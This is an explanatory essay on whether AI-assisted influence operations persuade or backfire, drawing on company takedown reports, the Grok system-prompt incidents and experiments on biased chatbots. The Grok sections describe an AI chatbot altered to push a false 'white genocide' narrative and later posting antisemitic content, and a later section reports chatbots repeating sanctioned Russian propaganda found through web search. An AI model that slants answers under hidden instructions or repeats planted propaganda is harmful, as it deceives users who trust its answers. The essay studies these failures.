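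It is unclear whether AI brought these outlets more listeners. Anthropic does not know how much of their output involved Claude, and one Telegram post that it could match exactly had only about 2,000 views. The model clearly helped a few employees produce more. Nimmo made the same distinction two years earlier, saying that AI can help an operator write and translate more but does not put the result in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

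### Borrowing someone else's credibility

An operator without an audience can gain one by pretending to be an expert or a journalist. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. On its website, the institute claimed to be in Israel and to have experts including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It published an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong person's name.

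Users in Russia generated social media posts with ChatGPT to promote the institute. Most posts had few views, but Telegram channels connected with the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3. It considered the institute more significant than the audience because the operators could use the institute again.

Two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, went further. In one, Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America through a fictional woman called Mia Clark. They hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio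 recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operators' most successful hoax used an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. They said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima, pretending to be the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a leader of the struggle for independence, while many Poles remember that members of his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish report on the story then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

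OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, its first at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). None of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, had scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rise is weak evidence that AI has made propaganda much more powerful, because the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The school hoax needed a fake email address, some knowledge of Polish history and journalists willing to cover the result, so a similar team could have carried it out 20 years ago.

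AI seems to have mattered more in the other October case. Operators in Iran invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles, mostly about the conflict between Iran and the United States. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the language sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago.

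The Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. The operators used the same model for both but reached much further through editors than through fake accounts. Placement may not explain the whole difference, because the articles were also longer and more polished than the comments.

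*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Linvill and colleagues, studied a news site with ties to Russia before and after it started using AI. The site began to publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones, even though the AI tools of 2023 wrote much worse than today's. This is evidence against the idea that AI inevitably makes propaganda too crude to work.

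### Mistakes that gave operators away

Many of the exposed operations made obvious mistakes. An article on the Burke Institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", which is usually called the "traffic-light coalition" in English. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. A Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Kenya Watchtower, a Facebook page that posed as a local news outlet on behalf of a Russian operator, had previously been called Farmtown5. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), the network-analysis company Graphika described much of the AI content in foreign propaganda as poor in quality and little noticed.

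Some of these mistakes came from using too little AI. OpenAI's models did not write the article about the Svetofor coalition. It looks like the work of an older kind of machine translation, and a good language model would have used the normal English name. The institute's promoters told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. Other operators tried to hide their use of AI. One removed the long dashes that people associate with chatbots from an article about Ukraine. This left a garbled sentence, but a news website in Ghana published the article anyway.

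Readers do not necessarily notice mistakes that an investigator can find. Investigators have time, training and access to prompts, while the editor of a small website may have ten minutes. One of the invented journalists in the Iranian operation, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer and was published. Screenshots in Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) show that anyone who opened the account information on his Instagram profile could have seen that the account was based in Iran.

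Whether propaganda seems crude also depends on the audience. Anthropic describes a man in rural Bangladesh who used Claude to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. He wanted the stories to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers with limited literacy, and he planned to feed them into livestreams for people who already supported the party. He wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". That is only his claim, and Anthropic found no sign that the videos spread beyond a set of Bangladeshi channels. But aggressive stories that would repel a newspaper editor in Dhaka might not seem suspicious to a viewer who already agrees with them.

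### Looking for a case of backfire

None of these cases shows backfire. To show it, a researcher would have to know what the operator wanted, who saw the content, what those people believed afterwards and what they would have believed if they hadn't seen it. The companies can often tell from the prompts what the operator wanted, and they have some idea of how many people saw the content. But they don't survey the audience, and they have no comparison group.

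Almost nobody saw the posts in the campaign against Takaichi, so they could not have done much to raise or lower her national support. A foreign attack could rally voters behind a prime minister, but China also put pressure on her openly after she suggested in November 2025 that Japan might help militarily if China attacked Taiwan. If that pressure made her more popular, the Chinese government's public conduct backfired, and the memes had little to do with it.

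A rise in the polls would not be enough to show that Chinese pressure raised support for Japan's new prime minister. A new prime minister may be popular for other reasons, and voters may like her position on Taiwan whether or not China objects to it. A researcher could test the effect by randomly showing some Japanese voters a report of Chinese criticism and comparing their support for her with that of voters who had not seen it. OpenAI's report includes no polling or experiment of this kind, so it gives no causal evidence of the effect.

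It is equally unclear whether the official denials of the Russian forgeries in Latin America helped or hurt the attacker. A denial exposes more people to the false claim, which might help the attacker, but research on corrections suggests that most people who read one will move towards the truth. The person under attack might also gain sympathy. Nobody has measured these effects, and any of them could be the largest. After the Peruvian school hoax, the only visible reaction favoured the attacker, as the Polish politician became louder about a view that suited Russia, though the hoax probably didn't give him that view.

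Sometimes an operator intends to provoke anger. One of the Russian operator's articles for African news sites argued that the president of Angola deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The operator told ChatGPT that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. If it had annoyed them, an observer who did not know about the prompt might have recorded a backfire, even though the operator intended that reaction.

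The French agency's network rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic suspects that a client with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo was behind part of the activity, but could not identify one. Backfire would mean moving readers away from the operation's goal, but no goal is known for much of the network's output.

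There are a few signs of source backlash after an operation is exposed. After OpenAI's August report, the children's agency UNICEF denied a claim on the Burke Institute's website that the two were partners. According to the American Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the institute responded with an angry statement, with no named author, disputing coverage in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Its website stayed online and continued to publish. The British site Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian journalists, took down their author pages. The operators lost some of their assets, but it is unclear how many readers heard about the exposures, or whether those who did changed their views of Iran or Russia.

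### The operations that nobody reports

The published cases are not a random sample of influence operations. If careless operations are both easier to catch and more likely to backfire, the reports will make both carelessness and backfire look more common than they are.

Suppose there are 100 operations, of which 50 are crude and 50 are careful. One in five of the crude ones backfires and none of the careful ones does, so the true rate is 10 in 100, or 10%. Investigators catch 60% of the crude operations and 10% of the careful ones:

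| | Operations | Caught | Backfires among those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 50 | 30 | 6 |
| Careful | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 6 |

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Anyone who studied only the 35 known cases would think that 86% of operations were crude and that 17% backfired. They would also miss 45 careful operations, which are the most likely to have persuaded people.

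The bias may be smaller for operations that AI companies find than for those that readers or journalists find. Readers notice strange phrases and implausible claims, the same flaws that might make an operation backfire. An AI company can find an operator through prompts that readers don't see, even when the resulting articles are excellent. The Iranian articles fooled a dozen outlets and still appeared in OpenAI's report. Linvill told NPR that the Russians' use of AI to save work had helped to get them caught.

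But operators can avoid this kind of detection by running a model on their own computers, where the company that made it cannot read their prompts. The ChatGPT user behind the campaign against Takaichi wrote that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models that anyone can download. Operators skilled enough to run their own models may also be more careful in other ways, so the most capable ones are probably missing from the reports.

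Other kinds of selection affect how successful operations appear. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical. A company that leaves out dull failures will make the average operation look more effective. But a company may also ban an operator before the campaign has had time to find an audience, as Anthropic believes it did with the French network. That network's small audience may reflect when it was stopped more than how people would have responded to its articles. AI companies also have a commercial interest in showing that they control misuse of their products, although OpenAI published its own Category 5 case.

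Better access to platform data would help with some of this. If X released data on which users saw the six tweets linked to Rybar, researchers could survey those users and similar ones who had not seen them. As with the Russian posts of 2016, they would still have to account for the fact that users choose whom to follow. Researchers could not run such surveys for operations that no one has discovered.

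## Chatbots altered to favour a view

The operators in those reports had to find readers for the messages they wrote with chatbots, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. Anyone who can change the chatbot's instructions can slant what it tells people who ask it ordinary questions. The best-known attempts were so clumsy that users noticed within hours. As with influence operations, careful attempts are less likely to become known.

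### Grok and South Africa

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can tag Grok in a public conversation on Musk's social network X, and it replies there, often to say whether a post is true. Its replies depend partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each question.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reversed the change.

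At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours that day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white people there, especially farmers. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025).

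*New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern the same day, and two other news outlets confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

xAI gave its explanation late on 15 May. It said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had got round the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers day and night.

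### What is known about the change

xAI's statement establishes when the change happened, that it was a change to the prompt, and roughly what it was for. The company did not say who made it. Many people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and often makes similar claims on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that he posted several more the day after the incident. That suggests a motive, but it doesn't show that he made or ordered the change.

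The only known version of the altered text comes from Grok's answers to users who asked about it. Those answers described instructions to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to mention it even when answering unrelated questions. Such instructions would explain the replies about baseball, but chatbots often produce false but plausible accounts of themselves. Grok's February description of its instructions proved broadly right, which makes the May version more believable but does not confirm it.

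Before xAI's statement, outside experts had to guess how Grok had been altered. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial reasoned that someone had probably edited the prompt, because a slower and more careful alteration of the model would have affected only answers to relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suggested a prompt edit, but thought that botched extra training could have had the same result. xAI's account supports the prompt edit explanation.

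Publishing the prompt reveals only changes to the prompt itself. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that the company may have used other controls, such as further training. DiResta argues in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that companies should disclose any manual adjustment they make in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision.

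The published prompts did help outsiders follow the next incident, because they could read Grok's new instructions rather than having to ask Grok for them, as they had in May. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. *The Verge* reported the new wording on 7 July. The next day Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI temporarily took it offline. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. Some users had asked leading questions, but Czopek quotes an expert saying that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers.

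### What the crude change did

The May incident caused source backlash. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote a post in which he first said he expected a full explanation from xAI and then, imitating Grok, veered into South African politics. The investor Paul Graham worried publicly about owners editing the opinions of widely used AI systems. The writer Max Read, quoted in Platformer, argued that such interventions may work against Musk because people who know an owner can control a chatbot will be as suspicious of it as they are of a newspaper or cable channel.

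The effect on belief in the claim is much harder to judge, because many of Grok's replies did not fully support it. Asked about a baseball player, Grok wrote that there was "no conclusive evidence of genocide". In another reply, it mentioned that South African officials and courts had called the narrative "imagined". Readers who already believed the claim would have seen Grok cast doubt on it, but those who had never heard of it might have concluded that it was seriously debated.

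Most of the replies probably had few readers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X between 7 March and 28 May 2025, a period that includes the incident. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. The study did not look at the South African replies separately, and it left out exchanges that the researchers could no longer retrieve, so it may include few of the replies that were later deleted.

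The AI Incident Database lists 22 reports on the incident, including *Report 5302* (2025). Press coverage exposed more people to the phrase "white genocide", but often with a correction. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025), for example, called the claims misleading and frequently debunked.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the incident made people search for the claim more, or believe it more or less. A rise in searches would have been hard to attribute to the incident, because the Trump administration brought a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees that same week, and Trump said they were fleeing a genocide. The known results are damage to xAI's reputation and more publicity for the claim, so the attempt succeeded if whoever changed the prompt wanted people to talk about South Africa.

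### Bias that users do not notice

A slight lean in a chatbot's answers to political questions is not obvious to users, unlike a paragraph on South African farmers in reply to a question about baseball. Several experiments have tested how such a lean affects people.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each participant talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants did not know that the chatbot might be biased. In the first task, they gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage), before and after asking the chatbot about them.

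The conservative chatbot moved Democrats towards the conservative side on both kinds of topic. On topics that conservatives usually support, their odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral chatbot. On topics that liberals usually support, the odds for members of both parties were about four times those of neutral chatbot users, partly because the supposedly neutral chatbot moved people in a liberal direction. That may also be why the liberal chatbot had no further effect on those topics.

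In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four departments. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one. The table shows, in percentage points, how people changed their budgets after using a chatbot biased against their own party.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
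| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's bias. Four differed reliably from the changes people made after using the neutral chatbot: education in both parties, veterans among Democrats and public safety among Republicans.

People who recognised the bias were influenced no less than those who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less, but the link was weak. These findings are only correlations, because noticing a bias could not be randomly assigned. They are still evidence against the idea that noticing a bias is enough to make people resist it. A user may see that a chatbot leans one way and still find its facts useful.

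A biased assistant can also influence people without arguing with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant suggested phrases favouring one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI.

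*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two larger experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Attitudes in a survey afterwards had moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Particle.news' summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale. It also reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text, so the effect can't come only from writing the assistant's words. Warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference.

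Reactance is unlikely here because an autocomplete suggestion puts little pressure on the writer, who can ignore it by typing another word. She may also think the resulting opinion is her own.

A hidden instruction does not always make a chatbot persuasive, however. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 Americans and assigned each a topic from a list of 50 controversial ones. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, instructed to oppose their view. Others debated with a version that also had personal information about them. A control group read a statement against their view and could search the web.

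On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbots' positions changed more, by 1.19 and 1.48 points, as they drifted towards the views of the people they were supposed to oppose. Participants noticed some of this movement but underestimated it. If an operator slants a chatbot with a simple instruction, the slant may therefore fade when users push back, because companies train chatbots to be agreeable.

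These averages could also hide backfire, because Jiang and colleagues measured how far people moved but not in which direction. In 25 of the 166 conversations, the gap between person and chatbot stayed the same or grew. This figure isn't a count of backfires, because a person could have moved away from the chatbot's position while the chatbot moved toward hers.

These results may differ from Fisher and colleagues' because participants wanted different things from the chatbot. In their experiment on obscure topics, about 81% of first questions asked what the topic was. Jiang and colleagues' participants were debating familiar controversies with an obvious opponent, and their control group had also read an opposing argument. Hidden bias may be most effective when people ask a chatbot for basic information and have no view of their own to compare with its answer.

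Real users would have trouble finding such a bias because each of them sees only a few answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok, tested in February and July 2026, by having simulated users with different politics ask about abortion. The average score for Grok's stance fell from 9.24 to 4.41 for strongly liberal users and stayed at 5.05 for moderately liberal users. Most replies took no position, so each of these averages comes from only 22 to 44 answers. The drop could be an ordinary result of replacing one model with another, and there is no evidence that anyone intended it. But a user who asked once in July could not have known that the answer might have been different in February.

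### Bias from the sources a chatbot reads

Outsiders can also influence a chatbot's answers without access to its instructions. Many chatbots search the internet before they reply, so they may repeat propaganda they find there.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, tested this with material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but it is a Russian influence operation under American and EU sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group, founded it in 2021. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral about 50 of the foundation's claims in English, French and German. Some were lurid, such as a story that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

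*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the 3,000 responses served the operation's aim by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate, and about 52% rejected or debunked the claim. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once.

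The researchers based their questions on the operation's own claims, which most people never ask about, so these figures do not mean that one in six chatbot answers about Ukraine contains Russian propaganda. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, objects that the questions were leading and that the test cannot show whether a model found a claim online or learned it in training. It also cites an earlier academic test of other Russian material, in which chatbots repeated falsehoods in only 5% of answers, mostly where better coverage was scarce. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model tested had since been retired and was never part of the public version of ChatGPT.

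The objections cast more doubt on how common the problem is than on whether it exists. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of answers from four popular chatbots to questions about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. A chatbot can cite a source while rebutting it, so this figure measures exposure to these sources rather than endorsement of them. Companies can block a website once they know about it, but DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) warns that there is no equivalent remedy for propaganda already in a model's training data.

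None of these tests measured what readers believed afterwards. Some readers would surely reject a story about human meat whoever told it. A less lurid claim would be harder to recognise as propaganda, because chatbots often don't reveal where their information comes from. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers to people who wanted a post checked named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches. Of the 29,294 posts that people asked about, only 3.3% displayed a correction from X's users.

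This arrangement also protects the propagandist from source backlash, because a reader who sees through a story with no named source is more likely to blame the chatbot or the company that made it.

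## Harm that remains when an operation fails

Most influence operations seem to persuade few people, and a crude one may even turn its audience against its message. A failed operation loses the attacker money and gives the public another example to learn from, but it can still do harm even if nobody believed its message. People may react to the operation, or to news of it, by doubting true stories, believing a politician who calls real evidence fake, or suspecting neighbours who share an opinion with the fake accounts.

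### Doubt that spreads to true information

A fake can leave people unsure without fooling them. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. More people were uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. This is a correlation, though, and people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to doubt the video.

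Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt real material. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI) before showing them political videos. The warning made people more likely to call a video fake, even when it was real, and did not help them tell the difference. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation on more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

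Warnings that make people reject more true stories as well as more false ones can do more harm than good, because most of the news that people see is true. Suppose a woman reads 1,000 stories, of which 950 are true, and a warning leads her to reject an extra 10% of each kind. She rejects five more false stories and 95 more true ones. The warning is worthwhile only if believing a false story does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

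Labels that identify AI-written text may do worse than general warnings. In an experiment in China, published in 2026, 433 people rated the credibility of eight social media posts about food safety and disease. ChatGPT wrote all eight, four accurate and four based on known rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red label above them saying that the content had been detected as AI-generated. On a five-point scale, the label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.7. People rated accurate posts about 0.8 points higher than false ones when there was no label, but rated both about the same when there was one.

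The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as lacking human expertise, which hurts a true explanation. They did not test this explanation, and they used only eight posts and a mostly young, well-educated sample. The result may depend on the country. In the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people considered headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate whether they were true or false. The effect of labels on false claims differed between the two experiments, but true claims lost credibility in both. Credibility also differs from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, labels had no significant effect on people's policy views.

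These experiments show that doubt can spread from false information to true information, at least for the few minutes a survey lasts. They don't show that failed influence operations have made whole populations more distrustful. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) argues that some adversaries want people to stop believing any source at all. It relies partly on a 1985 interview with a Soviet defector, which is evidence about what Moscow wanted but not about whether anyone has achieved it.

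### The liar's dividend

If people know that fakes are common, a politician can more plausibly call real evidence fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in five experiments, run in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made offensive remarks. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false and misleading or said the video was a deepfake.

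One version of the statement stressed that it is hard to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each version raised support for the politician compared with no response. In political psychology, 0.2 counts as a medium effect.

| What the statement stressed | Written report (four experiments combined) | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
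|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what is true | 0.17 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Blame for opponents | 0.21 | No reliable effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a claim that the story was fake, 32% to 34% said so. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less hostile toward the politician and showed no sign of backfire.

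The false claim therefore helps the politician, but it may help no more than a simple denial. In another of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim with an apology and with a denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also produced slightly more support than the denial, but that difference could be due to chance. Some or all of the dividend may come from denying the scandal, which politicians did long before deepfakes existed.

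A failed operation could plausibly increase the liar's dividend, but this is unproven. The experiments can't show it because they did not vary how much participants had heard about fakes or influence operations. To test it, researchers could tell half the participants about a failed operation, then show everyone a real scandal and the politician's claim that it was fake.

The effect on trust in the media was smaller than the researchers expected. Calling the story fake did not reliably lower trust compared with saying nothing. It left trust 0.12 standard deviations lower than an apology did, but perhaps only because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the politician's gain from calling the story fake, although the gain there was already small.

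The reassuring result for video may not last. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and AI video has become far more convincing since. Trust in video can also hurt honest politicians. If viewers don't believe a guilty politician who calls a real video fake, they may not believe an innocent one who says the same about a deepfake.

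### Claims of influence that exceed the facts

An operator with no real influence can still benefit if people think it has some. Meta calls this perception hacking. It exploits people's fear of manipulation to make them think manipulation is more widespread than it is. Just before the American midterm elections in November 2018, a website that claimed to speak for Russia's Internet Research Agency boasted that the agency controlled thousands of fake accounts and could decide the result. As proof, it offered about a hundred Instagram accounts, most of them new. The accounts could not have swung an election, but the boast might have led voters who believed it to doubt the count.

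Such a boast resembles the crude state propaganda that demonstrates a government's power at home, except that the power is imaginary. It also depends on other people to repeat it. Journalists, security companies and politicians sometimes exaggerate an operation even when the operator hasn't boasted about it. In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 accounts with suspected links to Chinese influence operations. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about data centres. Axios reported this under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026). The article says that opposition to data centres is widespread and genuine, but someone who saw only the headline would have got the opposite impression.

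Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats, published a study of foreign posts about data centres. Richards (2026) found in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that nearly all the study's examples involved foreign outlets or accounts translating, reposting or commenting on the work of American journalists and researchers. Alethea warned that such activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" if nobody stopped it. When Richards asked about the activity's effects, the company replied that its analysis did not try to measure impact and that to suggest otherwise "would be dishonest".

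Exaggeration of this kind is well documented, but nobody seems to have tested how it affects the public. People who read that China is behind a protest movement may lose confidence in public debate, or they may forget the story by the next day.

### Discredit by association

Exaggerated claims may do more damage to the people who held the view before the operation adopted it. Over the winter of 2025–26, operators who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients used ChatGPT to produce short comments and comic strips about American data centres. OpenAI found that they posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted this material on X with links to genuine news stories about electricity prices. Real opponents of data centres share the same stories and make the same complaint, so anyone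 who wants to dismiss them can point to the resemblance.

People were already making that accusation before OpenAI published its report on 10 June 2026. On 5 May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described the theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind the opposition. Later that month the investor Kevin O'Leary, whose company was planning a huge data centre in Utah, said that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government, and named several of their current and former employees. According to one of the organisations, Alliance for a Better Utah, he claimed it was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the group's tax documents showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024. Both organisations denied the accusation. O'Leary later said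 he had no evidence, and Richards reports that he now faces a defamation lawsuit.

On 4 June, Republicans on a House committee wrote to the administration claiming "strong evidence" that foreign influence was partly responsible for the growing opposition to data centres, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*. The next day, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported similar accusations from the AI industry.

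OpenAI's report was more careful than these claims. It called the debate legitimate and said there was no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. CyberScoop points out that the company is not neutral, because it has been raising money to build data centres. But OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that the operation had not created the debate and showed no signs of success.

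Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* predicted that OpenAI's report would help Republicans and developers who wanted to blame foreigners for domestic opposition to data centres. On the day it came out, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to influence Americans' views on data centres. He acknowledged in his letter that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs, but according to Fox News he wanted the department to investigate American protest groups for possible violations of the law on foreign agents. Five days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used OpenAI's findings to argue for action against China rather than against local opponents (FDD, 2026).

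The timing suggests that the report strengthened an existing accusation. But neither Gizmodo nor Michigan Public names anyone who used the report to dismiss a particular opponent, and O'Leary made his accusations before the report existed. The best-documented harm was therefore to the people he named in Utah, and it came from a false claim about an operation, not from the exposure of a real one.

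Some suspicion of foreign involvement is reasonable. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) considers the evidence weak overall but accepts that American groups that received money from a billionaire Masley describes as aligned with the Communist Party have helped block data centres in one or two places. However, the network-analysis company Graphika followed the debate for a year and found that Americans were leading it, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*.

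The accusations also did not visibly weaken the opposition. In surveys by the University of Pennsylvania, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in early August. O'Leary agreed to shrink the Utah project to a quarter of its original size. Alliance for a Better Utah made a fundraising video that mocked the accusation with a hammer and sickle, so the attack may have brought it attention and money. But opposition might have grown faster without the accusations, and a group with fewer supporters might not have been able to laugh them off. A federal investigation can also frighten people out of protesting even if it finds nothing.

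### When backfire is the plan

Some operators want their messages to repel people. Someone who opposes a cause can pose as its most extreme supporter, so that readers who dislike the fake supporter also turn against the real ones. The operation then succeeds when it seems to backfire, as with the article about Angola's president that was meant to annoy Trump's team. Readers have to notice the extremism without realizing that the supporter is fake, so a message that looks crude can work better than a subtle one.

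Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, progressive activists secretly ran social media pages called Dry Alabama. Posing as Baptist supporters of the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, they called for a statewide ban on alcohol. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the activists had hoped to put off moderate, business-minded Republicans. An internal report on a separate project in the same election claimed that the project had spread the idea that Russian fake accounts were supporting Moore, in order to discredit him by association. Moore lost by about 22,000 votes, but nobody has shown that either project affected the result.

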